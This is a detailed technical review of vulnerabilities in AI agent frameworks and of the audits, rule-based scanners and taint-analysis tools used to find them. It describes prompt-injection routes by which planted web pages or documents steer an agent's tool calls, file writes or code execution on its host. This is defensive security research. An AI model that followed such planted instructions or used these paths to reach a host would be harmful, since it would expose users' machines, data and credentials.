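On 18 June 2026, Microsoft disclosed AutoJack, a chain of flaws in AutoGen, its framework for programs in which several agents work together. The flaws let a single web page run code on the machine hosting the agent. Check Point Research (2026) included AutoJack in a weekly bulletin that warned that trusting outside messages can expose local tools and secrets. AutoJack broke the boundary between what an agent reads and the computer it runs on. A browsing agent can't simply avoid that boundary, because its job is to read pages written by strangers.

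*The Runtime Is the Bug* summarizes two more routes to the host, both described in Microsoft's advisories for Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks. The first let an attacker run code through the filter on a searchable document store. The second, CVE-2026-25592, involved a file transfer function. Developers expect such a function to write wherever its caller specifies, which is acceptable when the caller is their own code. But Semantic Kernel also let the model call the function, so an attacker who influenced the model could choose the path. Microsoft fixed the component and recommended a path allowlist for anyone who couldn't update.

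### How many flaws do reviewers find?

These cases are all successes, but Christopher Lusk, who was fairly new to security research, also reported failures. *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (Lusk, 2025) describes a month spent on nine frameworks, mainly reading code. (The article is dated April 2025 but covers OpenClaw, which first appeared that November, so the date is probably a year early.) Lusk looked for each security check at every entry point that handled the same data, and often found it missing from at least one. For example, a visual editor might block a certain connection between components, while the engine underneath accepted it from anyone who contacted the engine directly.

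Lusk filed 18 advisories. When the article appeared, maintainers had accepted and patched six and closed two as intended behaviour or disputed. Seven were still in the disclosure process, and the other three are unexplained. Six accepted out of eight decided reports is a decent record, but the sample is very small, and the figure measures precision rather than recall.

Lusk found no flaws in two of the nine frameworks. One was CrewAI, where Check Point later reported the PDF flaw. The results are compatible because Lusk compared checks within each framework, while Check Point followed a call into a library. A clean result therefore means little without a description of what the reviewer examined. The other was IronClaw, a version of OpenClaw's design rewritten in the programming language Rust. Lusk credits Rust for avoiding the flaws found in OpenClaw. Rust may have prevented some of them,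 but developers using any language still have to decide which users should have access to which credentials, and one clean audit is weak evidence either way.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the flaws in an agent framework human reviewers find. The nearest evidence is *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), for which Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. An agent framework is much larger, and many of its flaws cross several components, so a lone reviewer would probably do worse on one, though this is a guess.

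Comparing the lists of two reviewers who worked separately gives an estimate of recall, even when the full set of flaws is unknown. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws. If they also found half of all the flaws, the total is about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

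The published audits contain only small parts of such a comparison. Porat acknowledges that other researchers independently found the two LangGraph flaws that make up the chain. This suggests that several experts could find these flaws once people began to examine LangGraph closely, as many did in November and December 2025. The LangChain omission, in a library with far more users, suggests that popularity alone doesn't lead to such close review.

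### Where reading by hand runs out

Reviewers trace code by following calls, but agent frameworks replace many calls with registration. A developer adds a function to a list or marks it with a decorator (a label that registers it with the framework), and the model can then call it. Semantic Kernel's file-transfer flaw mattered because the model could call the function, and a reviewer who looked only at how the function copied files could miss that. Reviewers can address this by listing everything the framework exposes to the model before reading any of it, though this is tedious.

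A reviewer can't tell from such a list what the model will do. Lusk tested this in a small experiment with LlamaIndex, giving an agent several tools and a collection of harmless documents plus one that contained instructions about which tool to use. When the agent received the retrieved text directly, the planted instructions misdirected its choice of tool in 50% to 83% of trials. When another component summarized the documents first, the planted document had no measurable effect. Both designs pass material from the same untrusted collection to the same agent, so a reviewer would be right to mark both as paths from a source to a sink, but couldn't learn the size of the difference by reading the code. The experiment used one local model and a few explicit templates, so it's weak evidence that summarizing is a reliable defence.

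A missing check is also harder to notice when it belongs far from the dangerous operation. A reviewer who finds such an operation naturally reads the lines just before it to see what guards it. In LangChain, the guard belonged in a different function, which ran earlier and perhaps in a different process. Cyata's researcher knew that loading was dangerous but still took a long time to notice that the fault was in saving. Lusk's method helps when one piece of code has a check that a parallel piece lacks, because the reviewer can compare the two. It would have helped much less with LangChain, where the check was missing everywhere.

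A delay can also occur when a program stores data and reads it back later. Check Point reported such a flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework before the framework's general release. One user's injected text could place harmful data in a saved checkpoint. When a second user later rewound a session, the framework rebuilt the saved state and the attacker's code ran on the server. A reviewer who followed only one of these requests could miss the flaw, because the first appeared to end safely in storage and the second appeared to load the framework's own file. Microsoft paid $10,000 and, by Tal's account, reworked the framework's entire approach to serialization, so this was one of the few findings whose repair took more than adding a missing check.

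Some flaws do little harm unless an attacker can combine them with another. The advisory for LangGraph's deserialization flaw describes it as a problem that arises after a break-in, since an attacker first needs some way to supply the saved state. That is fair when the flaw is judged alone, and it probably helps explain why the fix came 85 days after the fix for the query flaw. The number of combinations a reviewer has to consider grows quickly with the number of flaws. The 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified make 110,215 possible pairs. Nearly all of those pairs are unrelated, but only someone who knows the system well can rule them out.

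A reviewer also has to decide how far below the framework's own code to read. CrewAI's flaw was one library down. Nested execution goes deeper in Cloudflare's Code Mode, which lets agents write TypeScript code that uses their tools. Porat and Tal started with Code Mode and ended up in workerd, the runtime beneath it, which Cloudflare also uses for much else. Check Point Research reports that Code Mode inherited five vulnerabilities from workerd that could let code escape its sandbox and expose other customers' data. An audit of only Code Mode's own source would have missed all five, two of which Cloudflare rated critical.

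The code also keeps changing, and every fix behind OpenClaw's steady stream of advisories is new code that someone ought to review. Lusk found two of the OpenClaw flaws by reading the project's own security fixes and searching for similar mistakes the developers had left in place. Tal told Claroty that the industry is building these frameworks faster than it knows how to defend them. Slower development wouldn't solve everything, however, since LangChain's omission stayed in place for two and a half years even though people could read the code the whole time.

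Even when a review succeeds, its findings may not reach the people who need them. Cloudflare fixed its own service but, according to Tal, declined to issue CVEs or advisories for workerd, which other people also download and run. Anyone who had settled on the January 2026 version would have received no warning from their usual tools that it contained critical flaws.

### Can coding agents replace the human reviewer?

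Most of these limits come from human attention. People read slowly, get bored, forget a function they saw last week and can't reread a codebase after every change. These limits underlie an argument that became common in 2026, that coding agents have made human code review obsolete. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so requiring a person to read everything either delays the work or becomes a formality. Agents can also review the code themselves. Straiker's preview of Black Hat 2026 says several talks show language models finding previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own, and it calls these results ready for practical use.

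The audits give this argument some support. Answering Lusk's question, whether each check exists everywhere it should, takes more patience than inspiration, and a program could test for this at every entry point after every change. No one needs to know a company's policies to see that searching saved history shouldn't run commands on the server. If most serious flaws are of this kind, finding them is limited mainly by how thorough the reviewer is, and machines are more thorough than people.

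One of Tal's colleagues raised much the same point, asking why the audit mattered when AI models were already finding and fixing vulnerabilities so quickly. Tal agreed that this was happening and called it the optimistic part of the story, but said that it still took a lot of attention from human maintainers. Tal expected it to be one to three years before most significant codebases had adopted such a cycle, and had not yet seen it in pretty much any of the projects that the team audited. This is a reply about adoption. It gives a reason to keep human reviewers for now, and it would lose its force as projects caught up. (How well AI reviewers perform in tests is a separate question, which needs its own evidence.)

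A more lasting reply concerns authorization, meaning who may do what. Code shows what a program permits, and an authorization flaw is a difference between that and what its owners intended. If the code doesn't record their intention, reading it won't reveal the flaw. In OpenClaw's flaw with Telegram usernames, for example, the code was consistent with its automated test. A reviewer had to know that the list was supposed to identify particular people, and that a Telegram username doesn't.

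Reviewers can also mistake intended behaviour for a flaw. Lusk reported a flaw to LangGraph, whose maintainers closed the report as intended behaviour. Lusk disagreed at first but later came to understand their reasoning. An outsider could make the same mistake about OpenClaw's shared sessions, which look like a leak to anyone who doesn't know the project's trust model.

But Lusk is human and still misjudged the policy, so this reply supports review by someone who knows what the system is for, rather than human review in general. An AI reviewer with a clear written policy may do better than a human consultant without one, and either could use a document like OpenClaw's published trust model. But many policies were never written down, and the people who run a system often don't discover that they disagree about them until someone files a report.

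How much work this leaves for people depends on how many flaws can be recognized only by knowing what the system was meant to allow, and no one has counted them. Access problems were common in Akhond and colleagues' study of OpenClaw, but their frequency can't serve as an estimate, because many access flaws are errors under any policy, such as a forgotten login check, and an automated tool needs no special knowledge to find them. For the rest, a person still has to say who should be allowed to do what, even if tools do all the line-by-line code review.

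## How well pattern-based scanners find known flaws

The simplest tools for line-by-line review are rule-based scanners. Someone who understands a type of flaw writes a rule describing what it looks like in code, and the scanner reports every place that matches. It can repeat the search after every code change, but it reports only what someone has written a rule for, and most existing rules describe flaws in ordinary web applications.

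Zhang and colleagues ran two popular scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on OpenClaw's past flaws, first with the standard rules and then with their own added rules for agent runtimes, which they call ClawAudit. The standard rules found 14% to 22% of the flaws, and the added rules raised that to between 67% and 75%. But only 6 of the 50 findings they checked on OpenClaw's live code were correct.

### How Semgrep and CodeQL differ

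A Semgrep rule looks much like the code it should find. Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax* gives the example `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)`, which finds Python web requests that don't check the other site's security certificate. The dots stand for any number of other arguments, so the setting can appear anywhere in the call. A pattern can also contain named blanks such as `$X`, and a blank that appears twice must match the same code both times. Semgrep parses the program before matching, so it can recognise a function imported under another name, which a plain text search would miss. Semgrep matches patterns within a single file.

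CodeQL first turns the code into a database. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, the database holds the structure of each statement, the orders in which statements can run, and the places where data can flow. Researchers search it with queries that can combine facts from different parts of the code, such as "this function opens a file, and nothing in it calls a path check". GitHub promotes CodeQL for variant analysis, where a researcher starts from one known vulnerability and searches for others like it.

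ClawAudit is variant analysis on a large scale. One of its published CodeQL queries looks for path traversal. It reports any call that joins parts of a file path if an argument's name suggests outside input (for instance, it contains "request" or "filename") and the surrounding function calls none of eight named checks. The query doesn't trace where the data came from, although CodeQL can do that. So it will miss a flaw if the dangerous variable's name doesn't suggest outside input, or if the function uses one of the eight checks for an unrelated purpose. It will also raise a false alarm when the check is in another function.

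### ClawAudit's rules and its benchmark

To choose which flaws to write rules for, Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE, a Microsoft threat model, to the trust boundaries in OpenClaw. STRIDE covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The researchers dropped denial of service because it mostly shows up only when a program runs, and repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs. They split tampering in two because untrusted text can either enter a prompt or steer a tool, and the two need different checks.

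| Category | STRIDE threat | What the rules look for | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Untrusted text in prompts, memory or logs | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Command injection, unsafe environment settings | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | Path traversal, unsafe links, weak sandboxing | 14 | 12 |
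| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Requests to unsafe addresses, leaked secrets | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorization | Spoofing | Missing or bypassable permission checks | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules, for cross-site scripting, bring the totals to 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries. Zhang and colleagues write that every rule exists in both forms, but the match can't be one to one because the totals differ.

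To assemble known flaws for the rules to search for, Zhang and colleagues took each advisory in OpenClawBench, identified the code change that fixed the flaw, and downloaded the affected files as they were before the fix. They split the 446 advisories by date, using the 229 from before 1 April 2026 to write the rules and the 217 from that day onward to test them. They finished the rules before collecting the second group and ran the test only once, so they could not keep adjusting the rules to improve the score.

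Zhang and colleagues don't explain one discrepancy in how they built the benchmark. In the main text, they start with 602 advisories and exclude 130 whose fix they couldn't recover and another 26 that had no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan, which leaves 446. But in the appendix, they report that only 365 advisories had a reference to the fix, which is too few to produce 446 entries.

### What the rules found

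| Scanner and rules | Earlier advisories found (of 229) | Held-out advisories found (of 217) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, standard rules | 58 (25.3%) | 47 (21.7%) |
| Semgrep, with ClawAudit | 150 (65.5%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL, standard queries | 28 (12.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
| CodeQL, with ClawAudit | 181 (79.0%) | 163 (75.1%) |

Despite having about 2,815 standard rules for Semgrep and 104 for CodeQL, the two scanners together would have found only 68 of the held-out advisories, or 31%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the rules and the code. The standard rules look for the operations and names that web applications use, and they contain nothing that identifies a function called `sanitizePromptText` as making text safe.

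The new rules did about as well on the held-out advisories as on the ones studied to write them, which suggests that the rules generalise beyond those particular cases. The one clear exception was command injection. With ClawAudit's queries, CodeQL found 18 of the 20 earlier flaws but only 6 of the 10 later ones, because two of the queries defined the ways of starting a shell too narrowly to cover the newer cases.

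Results varied much more between types of flaw. The counts below combine the earlier and held-out advisories, so the rule writers had already seen some of these flaws.

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep, before and after | CodeQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link out of a permitted folder | 15 | 0 → 13 | 3 → 13 |
| Checking something that can change before use | 10 | 1 → 9 | 3 → 9 |
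| Path traversal | 31 | 5 → 26 | 5 → 25 |
| Authorization bypass | 77 | 18 → 45 | 7 → 62 |
| Information exposure | 10 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 8 |
| Access through a user-controlled identifier | 10 | 4 → 5 | 0 → 6 |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 8 |

Detection improved most for the first three types, which tend to leave a recognisable pattern in the code, such as a file operation with no check near it. It improved much less for incomplete denylists with either scanner, and hardly improved for access through user-controlled identifiers with Semgrep.

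CodeQL's lead on authorization is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to how much code each scanner searches for a check: CodeQL recognises one anywhere in the surrounding function, while the Semgrep rules recognise one only right around the operation. But these rules report *missing* checks, so a scanner that recognises more checks should report fewer missing ones. Perhaps the Semgrep rules had to be narrower to make up for the checks they couldn't recognise, but the published results don't show whether this was the reason.

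### Does a hit mean that the scanner found the flaw?

Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as found if the scanner reported anything in a file that the fix changed. They chose this rule because fixes often restructure a function or move a check elsewhere, so requiring a match on the exact line would reject some valid findings. The rule can still undercount, because the cause of a flaw may be in a file that the fix did not change.

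I'd expect overcounting to be the larger problem, though the report can't settle that by itself.

OpenClawBench contains only the files that each fix changed, so any finding in an entry's production code counts as a hit, even if it concerns a different problem. On the live repository, Semgrep with ClawAudit produced roughly one finding for every five files, so a fix that changed several files had a fair chance of a hit by coincidence.

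CodeQL with ClawAudit scored hits on 8 of the 16 denylist advisories. Zhang and colleagues write that code with an incomplete denylist looks the same as correct code, because the only fault is a missing entry. If they are right, many of those hits must have concerned something else in the same file.

A configuration that reports more findings is also more likely to match a known flaw by chance. On the live repository, CodeQL produced 216 findings with the standard queries that finished and 3,756 with ClawAudit added, about 17 times as many. Some of the rise in recall probably comes from this extra volume. Scanning the same files again after the fix would help identify chance matches, because a finding that remained would probably be unrelated to the flaw. The published evaluation does not include this comparison.

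The test may also have been unfair to the standard CodeQL queries. Many of them trace data from a source to a sink, which they couldn't do if either end was in a file that the fix didn't change. When Zhang and colleagues ran the standard queries on the full repository instead, 21 of the 104 failed to finish within four hours each. These included the main queries for command injection and for requests to unsafe addresses, which an auditor of agents would want. ClawAudit's queries finished in seconds or minutes, since most of them check only for a nearby guard. Zhang and colleagues claim the timeout result only for this repository and time limit. Timeouts can't explain the low recall on OpenClawBench, where every scan finished.

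Splitting the advisories by date doesn't make the two groups independent either. Both come from OpenClaw, where several advisories often concern the same piece of code. The test is therefore good evidence that the rules can find later flaws in OpenClaw, but much weaker evidence that they can find flaws in other runtimes. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to transfer but haven't tested them elsewhere.

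The improvement is still real. Semgrep's count rose from none of the 15 link-following flaws to 13, and ClawAudit has rules written for that mistake. But the 75% is better read as the share of advisories for which the scanner flagged a relevant file than as the share of flaws it identified.

### What the rules reported on live code

Because an auditor using ClawAudit wouldn't know in advance which files contained flaws, Zhang and colleagues scanned the whole OpenClaw repository as it stood on 5 June 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Excluding test code, Semgrep with ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL with ClawAudit 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each scanner and judged three of each 25 (12%) to be correct.

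The reviewer counted a finding as correct if the code actually matched the pattern that the rule described, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The share of findings that were exploitable vulnerabilities could therefore be even lower.

Most of the false alarms came from the shortcuts that made the rules broad. A rule may flag a variable called `path` even though the operator typed its value or the program calculated it, or report a missing check that exists in a helper module where the rule doesn't look. All six correct findings came from different, narrowly written rules, such as one for error messages that reveal internal details and one for sandboxes that are off by default. The rules that produced the most findings had no correct ones in the sample.

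The sample's 12% precision can't be applied directly to all 3,473 findings, because Zhang and colleagues stratified the sample by rule. They spread it across the rules that had fired instead of drawing from the whole list at random. Suppose one rule produces 1,000 findings, all wrong, and another produces 10, all correct. Checking one finding from each would give an estimated precision of 50%, but the true figure is about 1%. Since the ClawAudit rules that produced the most findings did worst, precision over the full list may well be below 12%. But the sample included very few findings from each rule, so this is only a guess. Even a random sample of 50 with six correct would be consistent with a true precision from about 5% to 24%.

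### What low precision costs

Someone has to triage these findings. If a reviewer needed 10 minutes for each of Semgrep's 3,473 findings, triage would take 579 hours, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours. This estimate is hypothetical because neither the time per finding nor the overall precision is known for ClawAudit.

| Assumed precision | Correct findings | Reviewer's time per correct finding |
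|---|---|---|
| 3% | 104 | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| 12% | 417 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 30% | 1,042 | 33 minutes |

The total time is the same in every row because the reviewer has to read every finding to tell which ones are false. Precision determines only how many correct findings the project gets from those 579 hours. Even an hour and a half per correct finding could be a good use of time if the findings were serious, since an expert might spend weeks on a single flaw in a core library. But a correct match to a pattern may be harmless, and a reviewer who has just rejected 30 findings in a row may not read the next one carefully.

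A project can reduce the review work by starting with the narrow rules and by hiding old findings on later scans, so that reviewers see only what a change has introduced. It would first need to test those rules on a new sample, since one correct finding each is little evidence that they are reliable. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes false alarms from static analysis as a substantial burden on developers in general, and *SastBench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that try to filter them out.

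### Why Agent Audit's precision looks so much better

A different scanner, Agent Audit, has far better published figures. It checks Python agent programs and their configuration files. The paper *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2026) reports that the tool found 40 of the 42 annotated flaws in the team's own benchmark of 22 samples and raised 6 false alarms, giving a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%.

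The tool's 57 rules are designed around how agent programs work. It recognises 12 ways of marking a Python function as a tool, and it gives findings inside such functions a higher starting confidence (0.90, against 0.55 elsewhere) because a model may supply the input. Within a single function, it checks whether that input reaches a dangerous operation, and it cuts the confidence sharply if the data passes through a recognised safety check. It also checks MCP server configuration files for problems such as servers from unverified sources or access to too many folders. It leaves findings with very low confidence out of the results.

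Much of its advantage over general scanners comes from this wider coverage. With its standard rules, Semgrep found 10 of the 42 flaws and raised no false alarms. It found none of the flaws in MCP configuration and only one of the 12 exposed credentials. On flaws involving injection or code execution, where general rules do exist, it found 9 of 19. Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11 of those 19 and nothing else. (Its published recall of 29.7% uses a total of 37 flaws, not 42.)

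The test was stricter than ClawAudit's because a finding had to match the annotated line as well as the file. But it was also easier in one respect, because the same team wrote both the rules and the benchmark, and they don't report holding any samples back until the rules were finished. Three samples cover particular attacks through MCP servers, and the tool has a dedicated rule for each. High recall on such a benchmark shows that the rules work as intended, but not how many flaws they would miss in somebody else's code.

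Agent Audit's 87% precision and ClawAudit's 12% are not directly comparable, because precision depends on how common flaws are in the code being scanned. The benchmark has almost two flaws per sample, while nearly all of the code in a working repository is harmless. Suppose a scanner finds 40 real flaws and raises one false alarm for every 1,000 lines it reads. If all 40 flaws are in 1,000 lines of code, its precision is 40 out of 41, or 98%. If they are spread over a million lines, the same scanner's precision is 40 out of 1,040, or less than 4%. The two studies also covered different languages and used different definitions of a correct finding.

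A fairer comparison would need Agent Audit's precision on working projects, which hasn't been published. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Agent Audit's, reports 617 findings from the tool in six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The tool rated 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues call the scan a conservative lower bound on the security problems in these projects, but they don't report how many findings were correct, so the true number of problems could be lower or higher than 617.

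### When there is no pattern to match

Better rules would remove many of these false alarms, and following data between functions would remove more. Neither would help much with flaws that depend on what the developers intended, such as those in OpenClaw's handling of environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that one program passes to another when starting it, and some can change what the second program does. OpenClaw keeps a denylist of dangerous ones to remove before it runs a command.

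OpenClaw's list of blocked settings repeatedly proved incomplete. The security vendor Corgea reproduces an advisory for one gap, which OpenClaw closed in version 2026.3.28 by blocking more names. On 9 April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-cm8v-2vh9-cxf3* (2026) recorded missing settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) recorded others for software build tools. Another advisory, in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, covers settings that affect how programming-language interpreters start, a gap OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.4.10.

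Before each fix, the code correctly removed every variable on its list. The flaw was that the list didn't reflect a fact about Git or a build tool, and searching OpenClaw's code would not reveal that fact. A researcher could write a rule requiring the list to contain a particular name, but anyone who knew the name could add it to the list instead. A rule could also flag every denylist, which would be reasonable since MITRE's *CWE-184* warns developers not to rely on denylists alone, but it would not distinguish a complete list from an incomplete one.

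Ownership rules are also hard for scanners to check, because whether a missing check is a flaw depends on who uses the program. A program might load a conversation by its number without checking whose it is, so a user could open someone else's conversation by changing the number. MITRE lists this flaw as *CWE-639*, "authorization bypass through user-controlled key". The same code is harmless in a personal assistant with one user, and a scanner can't tell the two cases apart unless the code records who may see what.

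If a project normally calls a function such as `checkOwner` before loading a conversation, a rule can look for places that omit the call. This may be why CodeQL scored hits on 6 of the 10 advisories of this type once it had ClawAudit's queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest a tool that would infer such policies from the checks a program already makes, then search for places that break them. This would automate the comparison Lusk made by hand but, like Lusk's method, would fail where the check is missing everywhere.

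## Tracing data through prompts, tools and other agents

Many of ClawAudit's false alarms concerned data that no outsider could influence, because most of its rules look for a dangerous operation without checking where the input came from. Taint analysis avoids this by following data from source to sink. Researchers have used it on ordinary software for years, but in an agent program the data passes through a language model, and the code doesn't show how the model's output depends on its input. Since 2023, several teams have built tools that trace data across the model and have run them on thousands of public projects.

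### How taint analysis works

Suppose a web application asks for the name of a report, puts a folder name in front of it, and deletes the file at that path. A taint analyser starts with predefined lists of sources, such as the web form, and sinks, such as the delete operation. It marks the name from the form as tainted, and also marks the result when the program joins the name to the folder. If the program replaces a tainted value with a constant, the analyser removes the mark. When a tainted value reaches the delete operation, the analyser reports the whole route from source to sink, unless the value went through a function that the analyser treats as an adequate guard.

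Real paths usually cross several functions, so the analyser needs a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It uses the graph to carry marks from a call's arguments into the called function, and from the returned value back to the caller. If the program chooses which function to call only while running, the analyser can either assume that any plausible function might run, which creates false paths, or leave the call out, which misses real ones.

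A language model complicates this process at both its input and its output. The program sends a prompt to a provider's server and gets text back, but the code doesn't show which parts of the prompt affected the reply. The reply may then name a tool, which the framework looks up in a list and runs. In the two-agent program from the first section, no line of code calls the search tool, so an ordinary call graph shows it as a function that never runs. An analyser relying on that graph will skip the tool or assume that no tainted data can reach it.

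### LLMSmith worked backwards from dangerous functions

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) used LLMSmith, one of the earliest tools for this problem, to search frameworks for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's server. Frameworks at the time often answered questions about mathematics or data by having the model write Python code and then running it. LLMSmith looked for the public functions that could lead to the code being run.

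It began with files that call a function such as `exec`, which runs text as Python code. It built a call graph of each file, found the functions that called `exec`, then searched for their callers, and continued until it found no more. In LangChain, one chain led from `exec` up to a function that developers use to build an agent that answers questions about spreadsheet files.

That chain had a gap because no code in LangChain directly called the method that ran the Python. The framework called it indirectly, as it does with any tool. LLMSmith searched for code that used the tool's class and treated that code as the caller. This rule is crude but suits agent frameworks, since a developer who creates a tool and gives it to an agent normally intends the agent to run it.

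LLMSmith traced function calls but not the data passed through them. A call chain showed that a public function could lead to `exec`, but not whether the model's text would reach it or what checks the text would go through. The researchers therefore tested each chain by running example code from the framework's documentation with changed inputs. They found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, including 12 that allowed remote code execution. Developers confirmed 11, and seven received CVE numbers.

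Liu and colleagues also tested 51 applications and found that 17 were vulnerable. They chose applications that used the vulnerable functions or had descriptions similar to those of applications that did, so this result can't be used to estimate the share of all applications that are vulnerable. A later version, presented at a security conference in 2024, covered 11 frameworks.

### TaintP2X treats the model's reply as untrusted

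*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, International Conference on Software Engineering, 2026) follows the data as well as the calls. Its analyser treats the model's reply as a new source and traces it to a sink by ordinary taint analysis, without analysing what happens inside the model. The sinks are much the same as in older software.

TaintP2X (He et al.) treats function calls that return a model's reply as sources. It lists 97 of them, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries such as LangChain that pass requests on to a provider. Many developers wrap these calls in their own functions, so TaintP2X also uses a language model (DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiments) to judge from the surrounding code whether a wrapper should count as a source. It then traces forwards from the sources and backwards from 236 sink functions, and keeps the paths that meet.

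Two filters follow. The first removes paths where the developer wrote the entire prompt in advance, on the reasoning that an attacker then cannot influence the reply. The second uses the language model to go through a path function by function and judge whether any check makes the data safe.

Two of the flaws that TaintP2X found show why this second judgement is necessary. An add-on for ComfyUI, a visual workflow program, checked model-written Python code against an incomplete list of forbidden functions before running it. The coding tool gpt-engineer checked that a file path began with the permitted folder, but it did so before the operating system had resolved the path, which could then lead outside that folder. (OpenClaw's command checks had a similar weakness.) Both programs had a guard, so an analyser that only looked for one would have missed both flaws.

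He et al. tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws. It found 27 (77%), while LLMSmith found 17. Their published breakdown by type is more informative than these totals.

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Found by LLMSmith | Found by TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Database queries | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| File access | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Requests to unsafe addresses | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On code injection, which LLMSmith was designed for, the two tools are nearly equal. TaintP2X found three flaws that LLMSmith missed, and LLMSmith found two that TaintP2X missed. Almost all of TaintP2X's lead comes from covering more types of sink. (AgentFuzz, a fuzzer, found seven of the 35, partly because it couldn't set up and run many of the programs.)

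### What the filter removed

He and colleagues then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 GitHub repositories, each with at least 50 stars, and measured what each stage contributed.

| Stages in use | Reports | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from the listed sources | 218 | 79 | 36% |
| Adding developers' own wrappers | 263 | 95 | 36% |
| Adding the model's review of each path | 132 | 85 | 64% |
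| Adding the check for prompts written in advance | 114 | 78 | 68% |

The model's review is the most useful of the filters. It removed 121 false alarms but also 10 correct reports. The check on prompts removed only 11 more false alarms, along with 7 correct reports. Together they reduced the number of correct reports by 17, from 95 to 78, yet the study counts only four as wrongly discarded. It doesn't explain the difference, so filtering may discard more real flaws than those four.

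The judgements seem fairly stable across models. When He and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, the models' path reviews agreed more than 91% of the time. Matching reviews can still be wrong, but three human experts also checked 100 sampled paths and agreed closely with the model's decisions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85).

The study's main count is 101 paths in 75 projects, which differs from the 114 reports in the table. Of the 101 paths, 74 led to code or command execution. The team submitted 40 issues to developers, leaving out any that already had an advisory, had little impact, or were in test code, so the 40 should have been among the stronger ones. Developers had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. The other 33 may still be real, since maintainers may not have replied, but seven confirmations out of 40 is a much weaker result than 68% precision would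 suggest.

TaintP2X works best when a developer's own code receives the model's reply and passes it to something dangerous. If the framework takes the reply and runs the tool itself, the connection isn't in the developer's code. Wang and colleagues point out that TaintP2X doesn't directly analyse programs of this kind, and built AgentFlow for them. (The two teams overlap, and both are based mainly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, so their results aren't fully independent.)

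### How AgentFlow reconstructs the missing links

AgentFlow catalogues 143 constructs from five agent frameworks, such as the decorator that turns a function into a tool or the setting that requires approval. For each construct, it records what the framework does with it. The analyser can then convert very different code into the same kinds of facts, such as "this agent can call this tool".

To do this, it has to resolve names. In the two-agent program, OpsAgent's list of tools contains only the variable `send_email`. AgentFlow follows the variable back to the place where the program defined it, and discovers there that it refers to an MCP server with an approval requirement. From such facts it builds a graph with six types of node, namely agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mainly tools), memory and control policies. Three sets of links connect the same nodes:

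| Graph | What a link means | Example from the two-agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Component | These parts belong together | OpsAgent and the email tool |
| Control flow | Execution can pass from one to the other | ResearchAgent to OpsAgent, through the handoff |
| Data flow | Information can pass from one to the other | ResearchAgent to the shared session, and from there to OpsAgent |

The component graph is undirected because it only records which components the developer attached to each other. Control flow and data flow have directions, and they need separate graphs because they don't always coincide. For example, a search tool's results flow back to the agent that called it, but the tool doesn't control what the agent does next. When a control policy protects a tool, AgentFlow puts the policy between the agent and the tool in the control-flow graph.

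Even without searching for flaws, auditors can use the component graph to list everything each agent can reach, which they would otherwise have to do by hand. AgentFlow completed 98 of 100 sampled projects, typically taking 14 seconds per project. It recovered 1,008 links between components, while Cisco's comparable tool recovered 22. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the 1,008 links were correct, so these figures compare only how many links each tool reported.

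### The prompt-to-tool query on the two-agent program

AgentFlow searches for risks by finding combinations of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool that meet three conditions. The data-flow graph must have a path from the prompt to the agent, which means information from the prompt can reach the agent. The control-flow graph must have a path from the agent to the tool, which means execution can pass between them. The data-flow graph must also have a direct argument link from the agent to the tool, which means that same agent supplies the tool's arguments.

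Take ResearchAgent's prompt as *p* and the email tool as *c*.

| Condition | ResearchAgent | OpsAgent |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt can influence the agent | Yes, directly | Yes, through the handoff and the shared session |
| Execution can reach the email tool | Yes, by way of OpsAgent | Yes, by way of the approval step |
| The agent supplies the email's arguments | No | Yes |

Only OpsAgent meets all three conditions, so AgentFlow would report that ResearchAgent's prompt can influence an email that OpsAgent sends. OpsAgent's own prompt can also influence the email, so AgentFlow would report a second finding for the same tool. The number of findings is therefore not a count of separate flaws.

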